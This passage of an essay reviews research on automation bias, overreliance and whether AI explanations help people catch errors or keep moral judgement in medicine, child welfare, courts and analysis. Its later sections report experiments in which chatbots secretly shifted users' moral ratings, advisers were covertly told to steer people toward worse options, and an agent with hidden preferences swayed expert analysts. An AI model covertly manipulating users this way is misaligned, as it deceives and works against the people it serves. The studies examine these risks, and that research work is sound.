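Some hidden choices do more damage than others, though. Software that recommends whatever maximises survival gives the wrong advice to every patient whose *x* is below 60. If it instead reports the tipping point of 60 but hides how it counted the missing patients, it can mislead only those whose *x* is between 50 and 75.

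## Whether explanations help people catch the system's errors

Showing the surgeon how the developers counted missing patients reveals a choice they made, but the software's figures can also be wrong. It might report that the operation kills 30% of patients when it kills 40%. Unlike the patient's *x*, the death rate has a right answer, and the patient needs somebody to notice the mistake. Supporters of dividing the work hope that operators who see reasons will notice more mistakes than those who see only a verdict. Researchers have tested this many times, but mostly by adding explanations to recommendations rather than replacing recommendations with explanations.

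### How a causal account goes wrong

A user can draw a false causal conclusion from software that is working correctly. Suppose a model predicts deaths after surgery, and its explanation lists how much each input added to a patient's risk. The largest contribution, eight percentage points, comes from a strong antibiotic the patient has been taking, so the surgeon might consider stopping it. But doctors prescribe this antibiotic for serious infections, and those infections make surgery dangerous. Stopping the antibiotic would lower the predicted risk by eight points but probably raise the patient's real risk.

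Language models can explain the difference between correlation and causation, but they often leave it out when someone wants advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but didn't establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they were already trying to cut meetings. Okumura asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" in one version of each scenario, and for management advice in the other. A response counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as reverse causation, and not if it only gave a general warning like "Please consider carefully".

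Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the advice. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where the user wanted a proposal or a way to justify one, only one response in 200 was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the share of cautious responses rose to 73% to 100%.

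The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Only the academic version included a direct question about causes, so part of the gap just reflects the different questions. One of the four models also scored all the responses, although its scores matched Okumura's own in 90% of a sample of 50. But a manager who wants a plan rarely thinks to ask about reverse causation, so the omission matters in practice. Okumura suggests having one AI agent write the proposal and another check its causal claims. The result is also a reason for supporters of the division to have software set out the causal evidence before anyone asks what to do.

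### Measuring reliance

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the AI. In a common type of experiment, people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough, because some would have given the same answer anyway.

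Here are illustrative numbers for 200 cases.

| | Person alone would be right | Person alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (160 cases) | 110 cases: the person stays right | 50 cases: the person switches to the right answer in 35 and stays wrong in 15 |
| AI is wrong (40 cases) | 30 cases: the person stays right in 12 and follows the AI in 18 | 10 cases: the person stays wrong |

Overreliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Underreliance is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI are both right or both wrong, because choosing between their answers couldn't change the result.

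The person alone is right in 110 + 30 = 140 of the 200 cases, or 70%. With the AI, the person is right in 110 + 35 + 12 = 157 cases, or 78.5%. This is better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone, which is right in 160 cases, or 80%. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would be right in 190 cases, or 95%.

If an explanation makes every answer sound more convincing, overreliance might rise to 80% and underreliance fall to 10%. The person would then be right in 110 + 45 + 6 = 161 cases, or 80.5%. Accuracy would improve, although the person would resist only 6 of the AI's errors instead of 12. A different explanation might help the person recognise errors, reducing overreliance to 20% while underreliance stays at 30%, which would give an accuracy of 84.5%. A hospital that measured only accuracy would consider both explanations a success, even though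 only the second helps the surgeon catch more of the software's errors.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A pathologist might first estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, then settle on 40% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. The pathologist has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight given to it is 0.5. This weight measures the AI's influence, which is harmful only if the AI's estimate is worse than the pathologist's first one.

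Conversations with language models are harder to score because a user can accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or accept only part of a reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also tracking whether users open the sources and whether they achieve what they wanted. For factual errors, though, the simple table is still the clearest guide.

### Explanations that persuade

In an influential experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

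Perhaps people weren't thinking about the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make them do so. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

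*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 200 cases show the same pattern, with 70% for people alone, 78.5% for people with AI and 80% for the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Providing an explanation with the AI's output made no reliable difference.

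The average result over 106 experiments supports Green's doubts about asking staff to check software that predicts better than they do, but an average can hide a few kinds of explanation that work.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people decide whether to check an answer by comparing the effort with the benefit. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. On hard mazes, highlighting the AI's route let people see quickly whether it ran into a wall, and overreliance fell. Explanations that took more work to follow were less useful. Overreliance also depended on how much money was at stake.

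This could explain why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Someone who sees a few highlighted words still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. Following an argument for one answer to a law school question can be about as hard as answering the question.

The annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias is also partly about the effort of checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. In fact, the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors. Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other half, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared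 with 66%.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Each kind of error appeared in just a few of the ten tables, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference, which suggests that many people missed errors because they couldn't see what was wrong rather than because they were lazy.

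Medicine seems to follow the same pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It adds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Doctors using language models

A language model can explain its answer and respond to questions about it, which might make checking easier. The first large trials with doctors were disappointing, but mainly, it seems, because doctors gained too little from good advice rather than because they missed errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these doctors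 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Later trials had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, from 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI reliably outperformed the AI alone. Overall scores also don't measure how often a doctor resisted a wrong answer.

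Planting errors in the AI's advice is a more direct test. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who saw some wrong advice with doctors whose advice contained no errors. All of them had training in using AI and could choose whether to consult it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points less when some of it was wrong. Because both groups had AI, the gap measures the harm done by the errors rather than by using AI. Training and freedom to ignore the advice evidently weren't enough to prevent that harm.

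Visual explanations may not help people much in catching a system's errors. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Supporters of dividing the work could object that doctors need evidence about the disease rather than a picture of what influenced the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested software that comes closer to providing such evidence. It answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, saw the software's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

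The benefit came with a serious weakness. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the software was wrong.

| | Doctor saw support in a source | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: gave up a right answer for the software's wrong one | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Underreliance: didn't adopt the software's right answer after starting with a wrong one | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

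Doctors were more likely to accept an answer when a source seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. They didn't reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't prove the answer.

The overreliance figures rest on few cases, and nobody assigned good and bad sources at random. The doctors also judged the sources after seeing the answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the answer and source quality separately. Their results still count against assuming that evidence about the world is automatically safer than an explanation of the model. But doctors who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always rejected it, so sources can help when doctors can see that they are weak.

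### Experts doing their real work

Many of these experiments used people with no special knowledge or stake in the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that this explains much of the evidence for automation bias. Among the studies they reviewed that found the bias, five used online workers, who have a reason to finish quickly, and three used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. The evidence was much weaker in the studies with experts. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on suitable tasks.

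This is a small set of studies to draw a general conclusion from, and the review reports that nine studies found the bias but describes ten. The studies also differed in their tasks and software, so the differences in their results may not be due to the participants.

The strongest evidence against the claim is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

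| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The experiment was a simulation, and no patient's treatment depended on it. But radiologists read mammograms as part of their job, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the result.

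*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. On average, their estimates were closer to the truth with the AI. But one kind of genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells. When their estimates were checked against that threshold, the AI had led experts from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, out of 560 estimates.

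Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. They divided by all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so this rate isn't comparable with the 60% in the illustrative example. Dividing only by the cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right would give a higher rate. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some experts may have changed their minds just because they were looking again two weeks later. The screen always showed example images and marked the cells the AI had detected, so we can't tell from this study whether these explanations helped.

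With a ten-second countdown, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. They did not reverse right answers more often, but when they reversed one, their estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as in the mammogram study. Experience therefore seems to offer some protection, although neither study shows that it makes experts good at telling right advice from wrong.

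Experts can also reject bad suggestions and still miss what the software leaves out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled text with or without automated suggestions. The median expert accepted only 17% of the wrong suggestions. But when the software failed to suggest a label for a passage that needed one, experts who saw suggestions elsewhere marked 58% of those passages, compared with 74% for experts working without suggestions. Explaining the suggestions wouldn't correct this, because the missed passages have no suggestions to explain.

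### A child welfare hotline and a court

Allegheny County's child welfare hotline provided a rare chance to see whether professionals catch errors in real cases. Its software scores each report from 1 to 20 to help staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong information about some families, such as zeros in place of a history of involvement with the agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with the scores the software should have shown.

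When the risk was high enough, the software labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, a modest difference. Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

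The staff did this without an explanation of the score. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the missing history. They had also learned the job before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from looking at the original records.

This evidence is limited because the "correct" score was only what the software would have calculated from the right data, and that score could still have been wrong about the child. A fault that erases a family's history is also relatively easy to spot, because the history is in another file. Staff would have had no check as simple if the software had weighed accurate records badly.

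A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is harder to interpret. It tested a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime before trial. A judge saw the score, the information behind it and a bail recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge released defendants on a signed promise to return, with no payment, in 74.4% of cases with the score and 74.8% without. Showing the judge this material also had little overall effect on whether defendants missed court or committed new crimes.

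Automation bias clearly didn't dominate this court's decisions, but the judge wasn't necessarily catching errors. The judge may have ignored good advice as often as bad, or the score may have added little to the police statement and the lawyers' arguments. Imai and colleagues also found that the recommendations might be too harsh unless preventing new crime is given enough weight. So whether the judge was right to disregard them depends partly on how much a new crime matters compared with a defendant's freedom, which isn't a factual question.

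*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also found little influence in a trial with real patients. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and the notes of doctors who had its help could hardly be distinguished in a statistical test from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's conclusions, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

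### When checking is cheaper than solving

The best account of these results is that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. This is true of a highlighted route through a maze, and of a family history that staff can compare with the records. It may not be true of a citation, because although the passage takes seconds to read, recognising that it doesn't prove the answer may take a doctor almost as much knowledge as answering the question unaided. When checking is that hard, people tend to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds.

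On this account, some parts of the surgeon's table are much easier to check than others. The surgeon can't tell by examining a patient whether the risk of death is 30% or 40%, and one patient's death wouldn't show which figure was right. But if the software showed that the figures came from patients under 70, a surgeon with an 85-year-old patient would see the problem at once. The software could also show whether the comparison comes from a randomised trial or from hospital records, where the operation may look safer because the patients who had it were fitter.

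Finding out how much the selection of patients distorted the figures could take a statistician weeks, and no explanation will let a surgeon do it between appointments. The hospital needs someone to check the causal estimates before it installs the software, and again as its mix of patients changes. The surgeon can then concentrate on what the statistician couldn't know, such as an unusual illness or something the patient has just mentioned.

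The time spent on even quick checks adds up. A caseworker with four minutes per call may have time to open a family's file but not to compare every entry with the software's inputs. When errors are rare, most checks find nothing, so checking feels less worthwhile. Ibrahim and colleagues add that as AI improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect because its output is more convincing. An explanation that is useful now could end up only reassuring the operator unless it keeps pointing them to something they can check for themselves.

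Most of this evidence concerns software that gives an answer and then explains it. Miller's evaluative design might help people catch more errors, because it presents evidence against each option and gives the operator no answer to accept. It might also help them catch fewer, because a neat table of consequences could look more authoritative than a recommendation. A hospital could test this by showing surgeons the same wrong death rate in both kinds of display, using simulated patients, and counting how many notice it.

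## Whether the moral judgement stays with the person

Nobody can look up a patient's *x* the way a hospital can check a death rate. Suppose a patient puts *x* at 40 before using the software and at 70 afterwards. The patient may have learned what the lasting harm is like to live with, or the software may have persuaded the patient to have the operation. The patient makes the decision either way, but in the second case it is hard to call the moral judgement the patient's own.

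### Measuring influence without a right answer

Researchers can count overreliance and underreliance only if they know who was right. Moral questions seldom have an agreed answer, but researchers can still measure the AI's influence by asking a control group the same questions without the AI and comparing the answers.

Researchers can also choose at random whether the software favours operating or not operating. Surgeons who ignore it will then agree with it about half the time, whichever option is better. If surgeons instead agree with it 80% of the time, whichever option it favours, 80% operate when it favours operating and 20% operate when it doesn't. The 60-percentage-point gap measures the software's influence without anyone having to decide which option was right.

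Neither method shows whether the influence was harmful. A patient who first learns that the lasting harm could include losing the use of an arm ought to reconsider. So it matters whether the software only stated consequences, such as how many patients survive with lasting harm, or also argued for an option, for example by adding that most people adapt to the harm and that the patient should therefore have the operation. Supporters of dividing the work want software that only states consequences, but most experiments on moral influence have used an AI that argues.

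### A robot that decides who decides

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) came closest to testing the division of work directly. Its 72 participants, mostly young and well educated, supervised a robot searching burning offices in a computer game. Some decisions were difficult, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. The robot made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the more sensitive ones to the participant. Participants could change this allocation by taking a decision back from the robot or giving one to it.

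The robot estimated how morally sensitive each situation was. Expert firefighters in Rotterdam had chosen the features to consider, and 54 people had then rated situations that combined those features in different ways. For the rescue decision, the ratings produced this formula:

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

*M* is the moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6. *R* is the number of minutes before the building could collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not.

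Suppose the building could collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. Then *M* is 6.47 − 2.00, or 4.47. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One handed over decisions with an *M* above 3.5, so it would leave this decision to the participant. The other handed over only those above 5.0, so it would make this decision itself. If the temperature were below the threshold, *M* could not exceed 4.56, so the second robot would never hand over the rescue decision.

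Setting these cut-offs was also partly a moral choice. Verhagen and colleagues based them on how comfortable people said they were with a machine deciding. On average, people became uncomfortable when *M* was above about 4.2, so the researchers set one cut-off below that value and one above.

A third of the participants also saw a model explanation, which showed how much each feature had added to *M*. Another third saw a consequence explanation, which showed the good and bad results that might follow from each option. The rest saw neither.

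Participants who saw consequences overruled the robot more often than the others, mainly by taking decisions back. With the more independent robot, they took back more decisions as the situation became more sensitive, especially when *M* was above 4.1. The other two groups took decisions back at about the same rate however sensitive the situation was. Supporters of the division would hope for this pattern, because people stepped in where moral judgement mattered most.

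Overall, though, the type of explanation was only weakly linked to what people did. Across all three groups, participants took back only 27% of the decisions that the more independent robot kept for itself when *M* was 4.2 or more. The explanations may also have reminded people that a choice was serious, rather than helped them weigh it. One participant took a decision back because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions", and didn't mention any of the consequences.

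Consequence explanations did not measurably raise participants' overall score for meaningful human control. This score was the lowest of five measures: how well participants felt they could keep up, how much they knew about the situation, how well they understood the robot, whether they stepped in at the right times and how morally responsible they felt. Someone who scored 0.4 on understanding the robot and 0.8 on the other four would get 0.4, even if they began stepping in at better times. Understanding the robot was most often the lowest measure. Keeping up was the lowest more often among people who saw consequences than in the other groups, probably because they had taken on more decisions.

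Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the two robots, although one handed over 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. If people can miss this difference in a game they are watching closely, a busy caseworker could easily miss an update that makes the software settle more cases automatically.

The researchers wrote the consequence explanations by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the game. A real system would have to generate its own, and might get them wrong or leave something out. The experiment also didn't measure how good people's moral judgement was after they had taken a decision back. Most participants rescued every victim whichever explanation they saw, so the rescues don't show how good their judgement was either.

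### Triage in a pandemic

Taking back a decision is only one way to keep control of it. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of sharing decisions in a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds. Participants played a doctor. In one design, the AI gave information and advice about each patient, and the participant decided. In another, the participant assigned some patients to the AI and decided about the rest. In the third, the participant gave the AI instructions in advance, and the AI then decided about every patient.

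The study measured three kinds of control. Subjective control is whether people feel in control, for example because they had enough time and information. Normative control is whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines. Moral control is whether the decisions fit the person's own values. A doctor can have one kind of control without another, for example by feeling in control while breaking the guidelines or by following guidelines they disagree with.

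When participants received advice from the AI or assigned only some of the patients themselves, they felt more engaged, had more control and followed the guidelines more closely than when the AI handled everyone. They reported a lower moral burden when the AI decided alone. Some doctors might welcome that in a pandemic, but if the burden comes from seeing what a decision means for a patient, removing it may also give doctors less reason to think carefully.

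Instructions given in advance could in principle satisfy the tracking condition, since the AI would be responding to the doctor's moral reasons. But it is difficult to write instructions that cover every case. Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of guidelines that favour younger patients and fitter patients. These guidelines don't settle the choice between a fit older patient and an unfit younger one. A doctor who sees both patients can make that choice, but an AI working from the instructions has to improvise.

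The design with advice doesn't quite match the division of work, because the AI also recommended a decision. The simulation was also simpler than a real emergency unit, so it is better evidence about how to measure control than about how hospitals should run triage.

In an earlier study with a similar task, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) gave health care professionals an AI that explained its reasoning. The professionals hardly used the explanations during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the AI too much, though they said afterwards that they found them useful. They also felt less control and less responsibility when the results of their choices appeared only much later. Caseworkers are often in that position, because any harm from a decision not to investigate may appear months later or never come to light.

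### Showing a single risk

Software can change people's moral judgement without presenting an argument. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment in which 2,140 laypeople made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. Some saw an algorithm's risk estimate, and others didn't.

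The estimates changed both how much risk people perceived and how much weight they gave it. In the bail cases, people who saw the estimates reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, and this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, the estimates made people more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

In terms of the formula, these people received information about P and changed their U. The same could happen to the surgeon's patient. Suppose the patient would normally put *x* at 55, which is below the tipping point of 60, so the patient should decline the operation. A screen that displays only the two death rates, 30% and 50%, might lead the patient to give death more weight and raise *x* to 65. The patient would then choose the operation, even though every figure on the screen was correct and the software hadn't recommended anything.

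This is probably the most troubling result for supporters of the division, because it concerns the kind of output they want. Their best reply is that a risk score leaves out many of the consequences. It shows a judge the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, but not the chance that the defendant will lose a job or home while in jail. A full table of consequences might correct this imbalance, but Green and Chen tested only risk scores, so their results don't show whether it would.

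Some professionals keep their own values when they see a score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received a score for how likely a convicted defendant was to reoffend. The scores led to longer sentences for high-risk defendants and shorter ones for low-risk defendants. But the judges systematically departed from the scores to be lenient to young defendants. Young people get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have traditionally considered them less to blame.

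The moral judgement seems to have stayed with the judges, at least on this point. They had an established principle to rely on, whereas the laypeople in Green and Chen's experiment were making unfamiliar decisions without one. An operator's own values may be easier to preserve when the profession has already put them into words.

The Virginia judges also show how easy it is to mistake a moral judgement for an error. A judge can fully accept a prediction that a 19-year-old will reoffend and still think that the 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would say that the judge had rejected a good prediction. Apparent underreliance may therefore be disagreement about something the score didn't measure.

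### Giving reasons for a moral answer

An AI that argues seems to have a stronger effect. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people hear others give a wrong answer before giving their own. Their study had 165 participants, including a control group, and used 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, participants first heard an answer that went against common moral norms.

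Some participants heard it from six actors posing as other participants on a video call. Others heard it from recordings in a robotic voice, which they thought was an AI. The supposed AI gave one group only its answer and gave another group a sentence or two of justification as well, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that gave bare answers. The difference was 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did.

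Participants also wrote their answers privately. Among those who had heard the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed substantially from what the person wrote down, compared with only 2.6% among those who had heard the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people went along with the actors in public but changed their minds after hearing the AI. In interviews, people described the AI's reasons as a guide or a hint but still felt that the decision was theirs, with one saying, "I felt that the authorship was mine."

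The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's account of the scoring is confusing. Venerina and colleagues took their reference answers from the control group and had the AI contradict that group, but they counted answers closer to the reference as more conformist. Taken literally, this scoring would rate the people who agreed least with the AI as the most influenced by it. Other researchers need to repeat the experiment with a clearer measure.

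In this experiment, people dismissed bare verdicts fairly easily, often assuming that the AI was poorly trained, and reasons influenced them more. If the result holds up, it complicates the argument that recommendations should be removed because a bare verdict gives people nothing to think about. Removing the recommendation from a screen might achieve little if the screen still gave reasons for only one option.

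A conversation can also have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

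The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts people had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently than views on how wrong they were.

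The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is a weakness in the design. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even without persuasion, so this tendency would look like successful persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing.

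Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. This is only indirect evidence, because someone can notice which way a chatbot leans and still like it.

People can also be satisfied with advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option.

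Those advisers increased the odds that people would prefer a worse option by about five to eight times. Yet 76% to 87% of their users called them helpful. A hospital therefore can't tell whether software is consistent with its patients' values by asking the patients whether they liked it.

In all three experiments, researchers set out to push people in a particular direction. The results show what an AI can do when someone gives it that aim, and they are a warning about moral advice from a system whose aims the user can't see. They don't show that a balanced list of consequences would have the same effect.

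### Analysts who followed a coin flip

An AI can influence people a lot without deceiving anyone. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a trial with 50 professionals experienced in estimating causes from data.

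The participants worked for a fictional farming cooperative, which wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for farms. They analysed the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and recommended what to do. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four analytical decisions they had to make, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
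|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for existing differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly for that option without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly went against it. The participants didn't know any of this.

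They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference therefore shifted the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. But the agent had already influenced the recommendation indirectly. In a further analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

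Of these decisions, only the choice of how to weight farms came close to being a moral one. Weighting them by production makes a large farm's gains count for more than a small farm's, while weighting them equally treats every farm alike. A cooperative's members could reasonably disagree about which is fairer. An analyst who accepted the agent's preference as a technical matter would have settled that question of fairness without noticing it.

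Most participants had little chance to form their own view first. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

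But having a view gave only limited protection. When the agent disagreed with a side participants had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that neither research experience, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

None of the participants suspected that someone had assigned the agent a preference, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

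That last figure probably exaggerates how unaware the participants were. Someone who has to justify a decision will tend to give the reasons for it, whoever thought of them first. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they just went along with it. Either way, a manager who read the explanations would have seen little sign that a coin flip had settled most of the analysis.

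The trial had only one task, with made-up data, and the participants were new to farming. Almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. Most importantly, they had told the agent to take sides, and a company's agent might do so less firmly. However, KIberblick reports that an agent with no such instruction chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. So an ordinary agent also favours some options, and if everyone uses the same one, many analysts could reach the same conclusion without considering the alternatives.

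The agent was also useful. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation would have good reason to keep using such an agent, and the better its technical work is, the less reason anyone has to question its choices. This is awkward for the division of work, which relies on people trusting the software about the facts while judging for themselves what matters.

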